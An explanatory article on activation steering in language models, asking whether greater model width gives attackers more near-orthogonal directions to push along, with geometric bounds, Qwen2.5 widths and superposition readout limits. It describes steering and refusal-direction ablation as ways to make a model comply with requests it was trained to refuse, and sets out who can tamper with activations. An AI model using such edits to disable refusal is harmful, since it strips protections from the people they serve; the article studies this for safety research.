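# Does Widening a Language Model Give an Attacker More Directions to Steer Along?

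## What is a steering direction, and why might a model's width matter?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing its internal state while it runs, without retraining it or rewording its instructions. This state is a long list of numbers, and steering adds a fixed pattern to the list or removes one from it. Researchers use it to study how models represent ideas and to adjust what the models write. It also matters for safety, because the right edit can make a model comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse.

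Researchers call the length of the list the model's width, and it varies from model to model. A longer list has room for many more directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another, so it allows more pushes that barely interfere with each other. Larger models tend to be wider, so if every extra direction gave an attacker another way to push, models would become easier to subvert as they grew, for purely geometric reasons.

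### One vector per token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one token after another. Most current models are transformers, a design that stacks many layers of the same form. The model starts by looking up a vector, an ordered list of d numbers, for each token. Each layer then computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. It describes the stream as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to, and that does no processing of its own.

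Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write out the update for one layer. With x standing for the vector of one token, it has two steps:

y = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

next x = y + MLP(y)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small neural network that works on one token's vector at a time. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores become probabilities. The equations leave out some details, including a step that rescales the vector before each layer uses it.

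Layers only add to the stream, so whatever one layer writes stays there until another layer cancels it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. This makes steering possible, because a vector that an outsider adds halfway through the model reaches all the later layers, which process it just as they would the output of an earlier layer.

Width, written d, is the number of coordinates in that vector. Depth is the number of layers, and the parameter count is the total number of adjustable weights in the model. All of them tend to grow together, but only loosely. The Qwen2.5 family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a convenient illustration, since its open models range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, give these dimensions for a coding version that takes its architecture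 directly from Qwen2.5:

| Parameters (billions) | Width d | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 896 | 24 |
| 1.5 | 1,536 | 28 |
| 3 | 2,048 | 36 |
| 7 | 3,584 | 28 |
| 14 | 5,120 | 48 |
| 32 | 5,120 | 64 |

The 14-billion-parameter model has about nine times the parameters of the 1.5-billion model but is only 3.3 times as wide. The 7-billion model is wider than the 3-billion model but has fewer layers. The 14- and 32-billion models have the same width, because the extra parameters go into more layers and larger MLPs. Comparing small and large models therefore does not necessarily compare narrow and wide ones, and width cannot explain any difference in how the 14- and 32-billion models respond to steering.

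### Directions, cosines and features

A direction is a vector of length 1, so only its orientation matters. Individual coordinates have no special status in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change what the model does. Researchers therefore focus more on finding meaningful directions, which can point anywhere, than on single coordinates.

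The cosine measures how far two vectors point the same way:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the dot product (multiply matching coordinates and add up the results) and |u| is the length of u. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. A space of d dimensions has room for at most d directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but more can fit if they are allowed to overlap slightly. Two directions count as near-orthogonal if the absolute value of their cosine is at most some tolerance ε. With ε = 0.1, the angle between them must be between about 84 and 96 degrees.

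A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, define it as a function that assigns a number to each text, for instance whether the text is a question or how positive it sounds. The linear representation hypothesis connects features to directions. In its additive form, it holds that an activation (the vector at some point in the model) is a weighted sum:

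x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_N a_N

Each z is the strength of one feature in the current text, and each a is the vector that represents that feature. If N exceeds d, the vectors must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Garg and colleagues distinguish this claim from a stronger one, that a later part of the model can recover each z by taking the dot product of x with some fixed vector b, which gives the feature's readout. A feature's a and b may differ, and steering depends on both because someone pushes along one direction, and the push affects the model's response only to the extent that it changes the readouts.

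Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, and found that many of them justify their methods by assuming the hypothesis is true. The strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are single directions, is false. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, showed that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version, that some features are directions, has plenty of support but is hard to refute, because researchers can always blame a failure on having picked the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes could tell black discs from white ones only 62 to 75 per cent of the time,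 but accuracy reached 99 per cent when the probes instead identified which discs belonged to the player to move.

The weak version is enough for steering, because an attacker needs a usable direction for only one behaviour, not a linear account of everything else in the model.

Even for a single feature, "linear" can mean several things. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish a subspace sense (the differences between pairs such as "king" and "queen" all lie along one line), a measurement sense (a linear probe can detect the feature) and an intervention sense (adding a vector changes the feature without changing others). Steering relies on the intervention sense. They also point out that one can stretch or skew the space at the model's output and adjust the final matrix to compensate, which changes the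 cosines but leaves every prediction the same. Cosines there therefore depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, although rotating the space does not change them.

Lee and colleagues add a caution relevant to width: in a high-dimensional space, even the vectors for randomly chosen concepts are nearly perpendicular. A small cosine between two directions is therefore weak evidence that the model treats them as separate.

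### Adding a direction and projecting it out

Steering comes in two basic forms. Let r be a direction and α a number that sets the size of the push. Adding the direction gives

x′ = x + αr

and a negative α pushes the opposite way. Projecting the direction out gives

x′ = x − (r · x)r

which removes whatever part of x lies along r and keeps the rest. Many papers call this directional ablation.

In an example with d = 3, x = (2, 1, 2) has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, and r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) has length 1. Their dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2, so x has 2 units along r, and the cosine between them is 2/3. Adding r with α = 3 gives (3.8, 3.4, 2), which has 5 units along r. Projecting r out of x means subtracting 2r = (1.2, 1.6, 0), which leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2). The dot product of that vector with r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so it has no component along r.

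Suppose the model has two other readouts. One lies along (0, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to r, and its value stays at 2 after either operation. The other lies along (0, 1, 0), whose cosine with r is 0.8. Its value is 1 before the edit, 3.4 after the addition and −0.6 after the projection. The addition moved this readout by 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, which is the size of the push times the cosine. In general, a push of size α along one direction moves the readout along a near-orthogonal direction by at most αε. Near-orthogonal directions are separate in the sense that someone can push along one and leave the readouts along the others almost unchanged.

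The guarantee applies only where the edit happens, because later layers are not linear. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that intervening on one direction can change the effect of another even when the two are perpendicular.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) also observe, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, that a vector's length matters when one adds it but not when one projects it out. Arditi and colleagues used the same vector both ways and reported both results as evidence for one refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both operations as valid but argue that they support different claims. The difference matters for comparisons across widths because only addition has a size to compare.

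### Who can steer a model

Both operations require write access to the residual stream, which most users don't have. The clearest example of someone who does is a person who has the weights and runs the model on their own computer. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) classes steering as an attack for someone who has the weights but lacks the computing budget to retrain the model. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, group changes to activations with changes to weights as "model tampering". They see a risk for models with public weights, models whose weights might leak, and models that customers can fine-tune through an online service (though fine-tuning changes the weights and doesn't let customers edit activations directly).

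Whoever hosts a model can steer it too, and ordinary serving software now supports this. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in that modifies a model's activations as it generates text, with settings that can differ between requests. Customers could also steer the model if the host let them choose those settings.

An attacker can also use inputs that enter the model directly as vectors, not as text. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, points to systems that insert retrieved documents or images this way. Someone who controls the document store or the image has some control over those vectors without seeing the weights.

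Someone who can only type prompts affects activations indirectly, by choosing words. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that, under practical assumptions, a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt can produce. The intuition is that prompts are countable, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and steering from one of those points will land between them. They also tested three small models with an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations. It recovered the original prompts from unedited activations but failed at the first token on every steered one.

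The theorem concerns only exact matches. Some prompt might still come close to a steered state, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work, or might produce the same behaviour by a different internal route. There is also some evidence that the two kinds of access are loosely linked. Che and colleagues attacked versions of Llama 3 8B that they had trained to suppress hazardous biology knowledge, and where attacks on activations worked well, attacks through text tended to work better too. Steering results are therefore direct evidence about attackers who can write to the residual stream, but at best a rough indicator for other attackers.

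### From room to use

"Does width give an attacker more directions?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

Any space of two or more dimensions contains infinitely many directions, so a useful count includes only distinguishable ones. We define this count as the largest number N of directions whose pairwise cosines are all within ε of zero. N depends only on ε and the space's dimension d, so training does not affect it.

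Only experiments can show how many directions a trained model uses for safety behaviour, and the count depends on what qualifies as one. Wollschläger and colleagues set two conditions for a refusal direction. Adding more of it must make the model steadily more likely to refuse, and projecting it out must stop the model from refusing harmful requests without disturbing its behaviour on harmless ones.

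The effect of a push is hard to compare across models of different widths unless the push is measured in suitable units. If the coordinates of an activation have a typical size of 1, its length is about √d, where d is the model's width. That length is 39 for a width of 1,536 and 72 for a width of 5,120, so a push of length 10 is 26 per cent of the activation's length in the narrower model and 14 per cent in the wider one. Relative strength accounts for this difference by dividing the size of the push by the typical size of the activation. Two studies that measure pushes differently could reach opposite conclusions from the same behaviour.

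The simple argument for "yes" is that a wider model has room for many more near-orthogonal directions, and an attacker can push along any of them while barely affecting the rest. A defender who blocks one direction therefore leaves more of them open in a wider model. Fort makes a related argument that an attacker who sets one token's vector chooses d numbers, so the amount of output the attacker can dictate should grow in proportion to d.

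A model with 5,120 coordinates has room for more directions than one with 1,536, but geometry alone can't establish whether more of them affect refusal. A push along a direction changes behaviour only if it overlaps with the readouts of later layers, and training determines those readouts. A wide model might connect refusal to many directions, or to very few and use the additional room for facts, languages and programming. Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction was enough to switch refusal on or off in each of 13 chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

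## How many nearly perpendicular directions fit in a space of a given width?

Nobody has an exact formula for N, the largest number of directions whose pairwise cosines all lie within ε of zero. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, relates the question to sphere packing, which mathematicians have solved in only a handful of dimensions. They can still bound N from below by constructing a set of directions that fits, and from above by proving that more than a certain number cannot fit. These bounds are far apart at the widths of language models, but in most of them the width d and the tolerance ε appear together as the product dε².

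### Random directions are nearly perpendicular

Pick two directions at random in d dimensions. Rotating the space changes no cosine, so the first can point along the first coordinate axis, and the cosine is then simply the first coordinate of the second direction. That direction has length 1, so its d squared coordinates add up to 1. No coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine is as likely to be negative as positive, which makes its average 0 and its typical size (the root mean square)

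typical |cos| = 1/√d

This is 0.026 at a width of 1,536 and 0.014 at 5,120.

Cosines much larger than this are extremely rare. Lecture notes from the University of Washington build random directions from coin flips, which makes it easy to see why. Each coordinate is +1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, so the length is exactly 1. A coordinate where two such directions have the same sign adds 1/d to their cosine, and a coordinate where the signs differ subtracts 1/d. At a width of 1,536, a cosine of 0.1 needs about 845 matches and 691 mismatches, where fair coins would give about 768 of each. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, limits the chance of such an imbalance:

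P(|cos| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/2)

The same bound holds for directions drawn evenly from the whole sphere. For ε = 0.1, the chance that a random pair has a cosine above 0.1 in size is at most 1 in 1,100 at a width of 1,536, and at most 1 in 66 billion at 5,120. In three-dimensional space, 90 per cent of random pairs have a cosine that large. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, whichever point one picks as the pole. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure.

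### From one pair to a whole set

A set of N directions contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and every one of them has to stay within the tolerance. The union bound states that the chance of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the separate chances:

P(some pair fails) ≤ [N(N − 1)/2] × 2 exp(−dε²/2) < N² exp(−dε²/2)

If the last expression is at most 1, the chance of failure is below 1, so at least one possible draw has no bad pairs. A set of N near-orthogonal directions therefore exists whenever

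N ≤ exp(dε²/4)

The 2 in the earlier exponent becomes a 4 because the number of pairs grows as N². With ε = 0.1, the formula gives exp(3.84), or about 46 directions, at a width of 1,536. At a width of 5,120, it gives exp(12.8), or about 360,000. Increasing the width by a factor of 3.3 multiplies the count by nearly 8,000.

Still, 46 is a poor result for a space whose 1,536 coordinate axes are all exactly perpendicular. At this tolerance the formula overtakes the axes only at a width of about 3,230. The low figure comes partly from the strictness of the method, which rejects a whole draw because of one bad pair. It works better to draw too many directions and discard one from each bad pair. If N = ½ exp(dε²/2), the expected number of bad pairs is at most N/2, so some draw keeps at least half of its directions, which is

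¼ exp(dε²/2)

The next table applies both formulas, with ε = 0.1, to the widths of the Qwen2.5 models.

| Width d | Coordinate axes | Random, no pruning | Random, bad pairs pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 896 | 896 | 9 | 22 |
| 1,536 | 1,536 | 46 | 541 |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 167 | 7,000 |
| 3,584 | 3,584 | 7,800 | 15 million |
| 5,120 | 5,120 | 360,000 | 33 billion |

These counts are all guaranteed minimums. A better arrangement may contain more directions, and for the narrower models one certainly does, because the axes alone give more directions than either random method.

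### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Work on superposition often traces the exponential count to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 result about compressing data. According to the lemma, a linear map can take any N points into d dimensions while changing every squared distance by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, if d is at least some constant times ln(N)/ε².

To get near-orthogonal directions out of the lemma, start with N perpendicular unit vectors in N dimensions, add the origin, and apply the map. Distances to the origin give the vectors' new lengths. The distances between them then give their dot products, through the identity

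|u − v|² = |u|² + |v|² − 2 u · v

Lengths and distances have barely changed, so the dot products are still close to 0. Luisto calculates that the cosines can reach 2ε/(1 − ε), so the error in the distances has to be at most about half the largest cosine one will accept.

This approach guarantees few directions at realistic widths. Luisto finds that a common version of the lemma, with 8 as its constant, guarantees only 13 at a width of 768, even with a tolerance of about 1/3. The lemma is more general than this count requires, because it preserves the distances within any set of points, not just a perpendicular set.

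The constant 8 follows from a bound for preserving a single length. *Optimal Bounds for Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transformations* (2018) proves that, for small ε and δ, a random map needs about 4 ln(1/δ)/ε² dimensions to preserve any one length with a failure rate of δ. N points have about N²/2 distances between them, so δ has to be around 1/N², which turns 4 ln(1/δ) into 8 ln(N). The direct argument for cosines had a 4 instead of an 8 because a random cosine has a variance of 1/d, while the squared length of a randomly projected unit vector has a variance of about 2/d.

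Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, proved that for most tolerances ε, some sets of N points need a dimension of order ln(N)/ε², whatever map one uses. This bound applies to the hardest sets of points, so it does not limit the number of nearly perpendicular directions, which are easier to fit. *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction* (2014) shows that a dimension of order (ln N)²/(ε ln(1/ε))² is also enough for nearly perpendicular vectors. This is smaller than ln(N)/ε² when the tolerance is very tight, so specially arranged vectors can fit in fewer dimensions than random ones.

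Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, recently improved the lemma itself. The new version replaces ln(N) with ln(2 + ε²N), and its error is of order √(ln(2 + N/d)/d). Solving for N shows that a space of width d has room for at least

N = d × (exp(dε²/C) − 2)

near-orthogonal directions, for some constant C that the theorem leaves unspecified. The logarithm now contains the number of directions per dimension, N/d, where the older version had N alone. That makes little difference when N is astronomically large, but a great deal when it is a modest multiple of d.

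### Limits from above

One upper bound on N comes from surface area. Each direction takes up a cap of the sphere and a second cap on the opposite side, and no caps can overlap. For a width of 768 and a tolerance of 0.1, Luisto calculates that this allows at most about 2.5 × 10¹³⁴ directions. The same method would allow more than 10¹¹⁶ exactly perpendicular directions, although the true maximum is 768. Non-overlapping caps leave most of a high-dimensional sphere uncovered, so the area bound is too loose to be useful here. Linear algebra gives better bounds.

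The simplest of them is the Welch bound. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a short proof. Write the cosines between all N directions in an N-by-N matrix, which has ones along its diagonal. The directions lie in d dimensions, so the matrix has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, and these add up to N, the sum of the diagonal. For a fixed sum, the squares of d numbers have the smallest total when the numbers are equal, so the squared eigenvalues total at least N²/d. That total is also the sum of all the squared entries in the matrix. Subtracting the N ones on the diagonal leaves

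sum of cos² over all off-diagonal entries ≥ N²/d − N = N(N − d)/d

There are N(N − 1) such entries, and the largest cannot be below the average, so

largest |cos| ≥ √[(N − d)/(d(N − 1))]

However large N becomes, the right side never exceeds 1/√d. The bound therefore restricts only tolerances tighter than the typical overlap of two random directions. For those, solving for N gives

N ≤ d(1 − ε²)/(1 − dε²), if dε² < 1

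With ε = 0.01, the Welch bound allows at most 1,814 directions in a width of 1,536 and at most 10,490 in a width of 5,120, which rules out large collections of almost exactly perpendicular directions. With ε = 0.1, dε² is far above 1 at both widths, so the bound gives no limit.

Strohmer and Heath show in *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication* that the arrangements that meet the Welch bound exactly are the equiangular tight frames. "Equiangular" means that every pair of directions has the same |cos|, and "tight" means that the directions cover the space evenly. An example is a set of 50 directions in 25 dimensions, where every pair has a cosine of 1/7 or −1/7.

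Such a frame can have at most d(d + 1)/2 members in a space with real coordinates. Each direction v defines a matrix of all products of two of its coordinates, which is symmetric and so has only d(d + 1)/2 independent entries. If the directions are equiangular, their matrices are linearly independent, so there cannot be more of them than independent entries. This limit is about 1.2 million for a width of 1,536 and 13.1 million for a width of 5,120.

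A perfect arrangement cannot have more directions than this limit, but N can exceed it if the overlaps are slightly uneven or slightly larger. Some smaller sizes have no perfect arrangement either. For five directions in three dimensions, the Welch bound is 1/√6, or 0.41, but Strohmer and Heath note that the best possible arrangement has cosines of 1/√5, or 0.45.

The Welch bound stops working at looser tolerances, so they require a different method. In *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, Alon raises every entry of the cosine matrix to a power q. The diagonal entries stay at 1 and the overlaps shrink from ε to ε^q, but the number of nonzero eigenvalues can rise from d to the number of ways of choosing q items from d types with repetition, which is d(d + 1)/2 for q = 2. Applying the Welch argument to the matrix of squared entries shows that a tolerance of exactly 1/√d allows no more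 than about d² directions, or 26 million at a width of 5,120.

By choosing q to suit the tolerance, Alon proves a bound that holds for any ε between 1/√N and 1/2:

ln(N) ≤ dε² ln(1/ε)/a

where a is a constant whose value the theorem does not specify. It rules out anything faster than exponential growth in d at a fixed tolerance. Random directions already achieve exponential growth, so the two sides agree about its form. What they leave open is the rate, where the exponents differ by a constant and a factor of ln(1/ε), and in an exponent even a small difference can mean many orders of magnitude.

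### Directions that an optimiser spreads apart

Computer searches have found arrangements between these limits at realistic widths. Luisto started from random directions and moved them step by step to reduce a repulsive energy between them. For 8,000 directions, the largest overlap in the best arrangement found was 0.103 at a width of 512, 0.082 at 768, 0.071 at 1,024 and 0.053 at 2,048. At a width of 768 and a tolerance of 0.082, where the search fitted 8,000 directions, the unpruned random formula guarantees only three. The overlaps fell roughly as 1/√d, so extra width can keep the same number of directions further apart.

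Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, ran a larger experiment and fitted formulas to the results. In the first part, for each combination of N and d, Guha drew 1,000 sets of random directions and kept the set whose worst pair overlapped least. The formula N = exp(dε²/C) fit the results well with C = 3.029. The union bound gives C = 4, and part of the improvement comes from keeping the best of 1,000 draws.

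Guha then applied the formula to Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with a width of 4,096. The tolerance was 0.0645, an estimate from the model's embeddings (the vectors it looks up for each token). This makes dε² equal to 17.04, so the formula gives exp(17.04/3.029), or about 277 directions. With C = 4, the number would be 71.

Guha's comparison of the model's 32,000-token vocabulary with the figure of 277 doesn't support the conclusion that training packs directions far more tightly than chance allows. Guha set the tolerance at the average cosine between embeddings plus two standard deviations, so some pairs exceed it, but the figure of 277 requires that no pair does. Random directions at this width have an average cosine of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/64, so Guha's measure would give about 0.031 for any number of them, a tighter tolerance than the trained model's 0.0645.

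The second part of the experiment does not depend on that argument. Guha started with N random directions and used gradient descent to minimise the sum of all the overlaps, each raised to a power between 40 and 60. A power that high makes the pairs with the largest overlaps dominate the sum, so the optimiser mostly pushes those apart. The widths ranged from 32 to 4,096 and the number of directions from 2,000 to 32,000. After 5,000 steps, Guha recorded the largest remaining overlap.

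The random-direction formula fitted these results very badly, with an average error of about 975 per cent even after Guha adjusted its constant. Replacing ln(N) with ln(N/d) brought the error down to 7.9 per cent. Solved for N, the new formula is

N = d exp(dε²/C), with C ≈ 1.293

Apart from a small correction, this has the same form as the count that follows from Jain's theorem, so there is a mathematical reason to expect it. Guha also fitted a fuller version with four adjustable constants, which reduced the average error to 5.4 per cent. For Llama 2 7B, this version gives about 40 million directions.

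The figure of 40 million is a long extrapolation. The experiment stopped at 32,000 directions, which is about 8 per dimension at a width of 4,096, while 40 million is nearly 10,000 per dimension. The simpler formula fits the data almost as well but gives about 2.2 billion for the same model, more than 50 times as many.

The fuller version also conflicts with a proven minimum at large widths. Its exponent grows roughly as d^0.67, but the random construction proves that an exponent proportional to d is achievable, so the fitted curve must eventually fall below what is guaranteed. It already does for Llama 2 70B, one of the models in Guha's list, which has a width of 8,192 and an estimated tolerance of 0.0996. Guha reports a capacity of 8 × 10¹⁵ directions for this model, but pruned random directions guarantee at least 1.1 × 10¹⁷. Guha describes capacity as an upper bound, but the formula is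 fitted to the results of one optimiser, and another may do better or worse. For 8,000 directions at a width of 768, Guha's simpler formula gives a largest overlap of 0.063, against Luisto's 0.082.

Guha recommends using the capacities only to compare models, partly because they are so sensitive to the tolerance, ε. In the fuller version, widening a model from 2,048 to 3,072 with ε = 0.09 multiplies the count by 30. Loosening ε from 0.05 to 0.09 at a width of 8,192 multiplies it by nearly a million. An error in estimating ε can therefore outweigh a large difference in width. Guha adds that a model may not have learned to use the room it has.

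### Fixed and shrinking tolerances

Whether widening a model adds an enormous number of directions or a modest one depends on what happens to the tolerance. If ε stays fixed, dε² grows in proportion to d, and both the random formula and Guha's simpler one grow exponentially. Suppose instead that the tolerance shrinks with width at the same rate as the typical overlap of two random directions:

ε = c/√d

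for some fixed number c. Then dε² = c², and the width cancels. The random construction gives

N = exp(dε²/4) = exp(c²/4)

which does not depend on d at all. Pruning gives a larger number, ¼ exp(c²/2), but that is constant too. Guha's formula keeps the d in front of the exponential:

N = d exp(dε²/1.293) = d exp(c²/1.293)

so the count grows only in proportion to width. With c = 2, it is about 22 directions per dimension at every width.

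The next table compares two ways of widening the space from 1,536 to 5,120. At the starting width, c = 2, which makes the tolerance 0.051.

| | d = 1,536, ε = 0.051 | d = 5,120, ε still 0.051 | d = 5,120, ε down to 0.028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dε² | 4 | 13.3 | 4 |
| Random, no pruning | 2.7 | 28 | 2.7 |
| Guha's simpler formula | 34,000 | 154 million | 113,000 |

The figure of 154 million is also extrapolated far beyond the data, but the contrast does not depend on its exact value. The fitted count rises by a factor of about 4,500 with a fixed tolerance, compared with 3.3, the same factor as the width, with the shrinking one.

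To keep both the relative strength of a push and its side effects fixed as width grows, an attacker needs a tolerance ε that shrinks as 1/√d. A push of size α changes a nearly orthogonal readout by at most αε, and at a fixed relative strength α grows as √d. If coordinates have a typical size of 1 and ε stays at 0.051, a push with a relative strength of 10 per cent can move the other readouts by up to 0.20 at a width of 1,536 and up to 0.37 at 5,120. A readout along a typical direction has a size of about 1 at either width, so the wider space allows worse side effects. Reducing ε to 0.028 in the wider space brings the limit back to 0.20. When ε shrinks as 1/√d, the number of directions in Guha's formula grows in proportion to width. How overlaps in trained models change with width has to be measured. Shi and colleagues also point out that keeping each pair of directions nearly orthogonal does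 not guarantee that a model can read them back when several are active together.

Special arrangements can exceed proportional growth, fitting many more directions than an optimiser that starts from random ones. For any prime number m of at least 5, Strohmer and Heath describe a set of m² vectors with m complex coordinates, in which no two overlap by more than 1/√m. A complex coordinate is a pair of real numbers, so the same vectors fit into 2m real dimensions, where their overlaps are no larger. With m = 2,039, this gives about 4.2 million directions in a width of 4,096, none overlapping by more than 0.0222. Guha's simpler formula gives about 19,000 for the same width and overlap limit.

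This design amounts to a tolerance of about √2/√d and a count of about d²/4, so N can grow as the square of the width even while the tolerance shrinks. Exponential growth is impossible, however. Putting ε = c/√d into Alon's bound gives

ln(N) ≤ (c²/a) ln(√d/c)

and a logarithm of N that grows only as the logarithm of d means that N can grow no faster than a fixed power of the width.

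## How many of those directions can a model read separately?

The counts so far compare directions two at a time, but a piece of text usually activates many features at once. Because their directions overlap slightly, each active feature adds a little interference to the readouts of the others. This interference can add up until the model can no longer read the features separately.

The effect is easiest to see with large overlaps. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that every pair has a cosine of −1/2. Each feature has a strength of zero or more, and the model reads it by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. ReLU, a function often used in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero, which gives the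 correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. Three features can therefore fit in two dimensions if only one is active at a time.

If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the readouts are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. After ReLU, only the two active features remain, at half their true strengths. If all three features are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, which is also the activation when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell those two cases apart.

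### One fixed readout per feature

If the activation x is the weighted sum z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … of the linear representation hypothesis, reading feature i with a fixed vector b_i gives

b_i · x = z_i (b_i · a_i) + the sum of z_j (b_i · a_j) over all other features j

The first term is the signal and the rest is interference. In the simplest case, each feature's a and b are the same unit vector. If at most k features are active, with strengths between −1 and 1, and no cosine exceeds ε in size, the interference is at most kε. To keep the error below some limit η, it is enough to set ε = η/k. The formula for random directions, N ≤ exp(dε²/4), then gives a width that is large enough:

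d = 4k² ln(N)/η²

Garg and colleagues show that a width of order k² log N is enough to read N features separately when k of them are active at once. An error limit of 1/2 is just tight enough to distinguish a strength of 0 from a strength of 1. With that limit, the formula gives a width of about 22,000 for a million features with 10 active at once. For a fixed k, the number of readable features still grows exponentially with width, but doubling k quadruples the width needed for the same N.

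Garg and colleagues also prove that nearly this much width is necessary, at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(N/k), whatever vectors the model uses for writing and reading. To prove this, they assume a smaller width and find a combination of features that breaks some readout.

Garg and colleagues put the numbers b_i · a_j in an N-by-N table. The diagonal entries must be close to 1 because each readout has to register its own feature, and the table's rank (its number of independent rows) cannot exceed d. By Alon's rank bound, the other entries in such a table cannot all be small. They apply the bound to every group of N/(4k + 1) features and conclude that each group must contain a pair in which one feature's readout picks up more than η/k from the other.

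Next, they draw a graph with a point for each feature and a line joining every such pair. Because every group of that size contains a line, Turán's theorem implies that the graph has enough lines that some readout must pick up more than η/k from each of 2k other features. At least k of those features shift the readout the same way. A text that activates those k at full strength moves the readout by more than η, even though the feature the readout is meant to detect is absent.

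The readouts must work for every combination of up to k features, at every strength between −1 and 1, and the error limit applies to the worst readout rather than the average. The proof does not cover very small error limits (below about 0.07 in the example above). Adding a bias and an increasing function such as ReLU after the readout does not avoid the bound, because a plain threshold on the readout would detect the same features. Shi and colleagues caution that the theorem does not limit average accuracy on realistic inputs, or decoders that do more nonlinear computation.

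### Decoders that search for the answer

Such decoders need much less width. They come from compressed sensing, which studies how to reconstruct a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero. One classical decoder finds the list of feature strengths that would produce the observed activation and has the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable feature vectors, it recovers every combination of up to k features exactly at a width of order k log(N/k), which is linear in k apart from the logarithm, instead of nearly quadratic.

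The vectors are suitable only if different combinations of k features always produce different activations. If two combinations produced the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of up to 2k features that adds up to zero. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, therefore require the length of every combination of up to 2k features to be at least a fixed fraction of the length of its vector of strengths. Random directions satisfy this with high probability if the space is wide enough.

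A single layer cannot run such a search, but several layers together might. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) cites a proof that transformers can run similar step-by-step decoders. A model could then store features that no single linear readout detects, although Vompa calls the connection to real language models speculative.

### Typical combinations need less width

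Even linear readouts do much better on typical inputs than on the worst ones, because random interference partly cancels. If the directions are random, each active feature shifts an unrelated readout by about 1/√d and is as likely to raise it as to lower it. The shifts from k active features typically add up to about √(k/d), whereas they would add up to about k/√d if they all had the same sign.

Vompa turns this into a guarantee for any one set of k active features, chosen without looking at the directions. The chance that a given readout is off by more than η is at most 2 exp(−dη²/(2k)). Adding up this chance over N readouts shows that all of them are accurate, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

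d ≥ (2k/η²) ln(2N/δ)

This leaves out a separate allowance for noise. Vompa simulated random directions at widths up to 512, with up to 4,096 features and 40,000 trials per setting. When failures were rare, assuming the interference followed a bell curve gave a close prediction of how often they occurred.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, find where reading starts to fail when both the directions and the set of active features are random. With the best detection threshold, the critical width is about

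2k(√ln(k) + √ln(N − k))²

Below this width, some readout will almost certainly be wrong. The formula becomes exact only as k and N/k grow, so it is rough for small k. The next table compares the results for a million features, with an error limit of 1/2 and δ = 1 per cent where they apply. The last row uses 2k ln(N/k), which Li and colleagues quote from earlier work on compressed sensing. It applies to typical combinations with no negative strengths.

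| Task | Width for k = 10 | Width for k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readouts, every combination (sufficient) | 22,000 | 88,000 |
| Linear readouts, one fixed combination (sufficient) | 1,530 | 3,060 |
| Linear readouts, random combination (critical) | 550 | 1,190 |
| Search decoder, typical combination (critical) | 230 | 430 |

Most of the gap between the second and third rows comes from the choice of threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the critical width for 10 active features is about 1,100.

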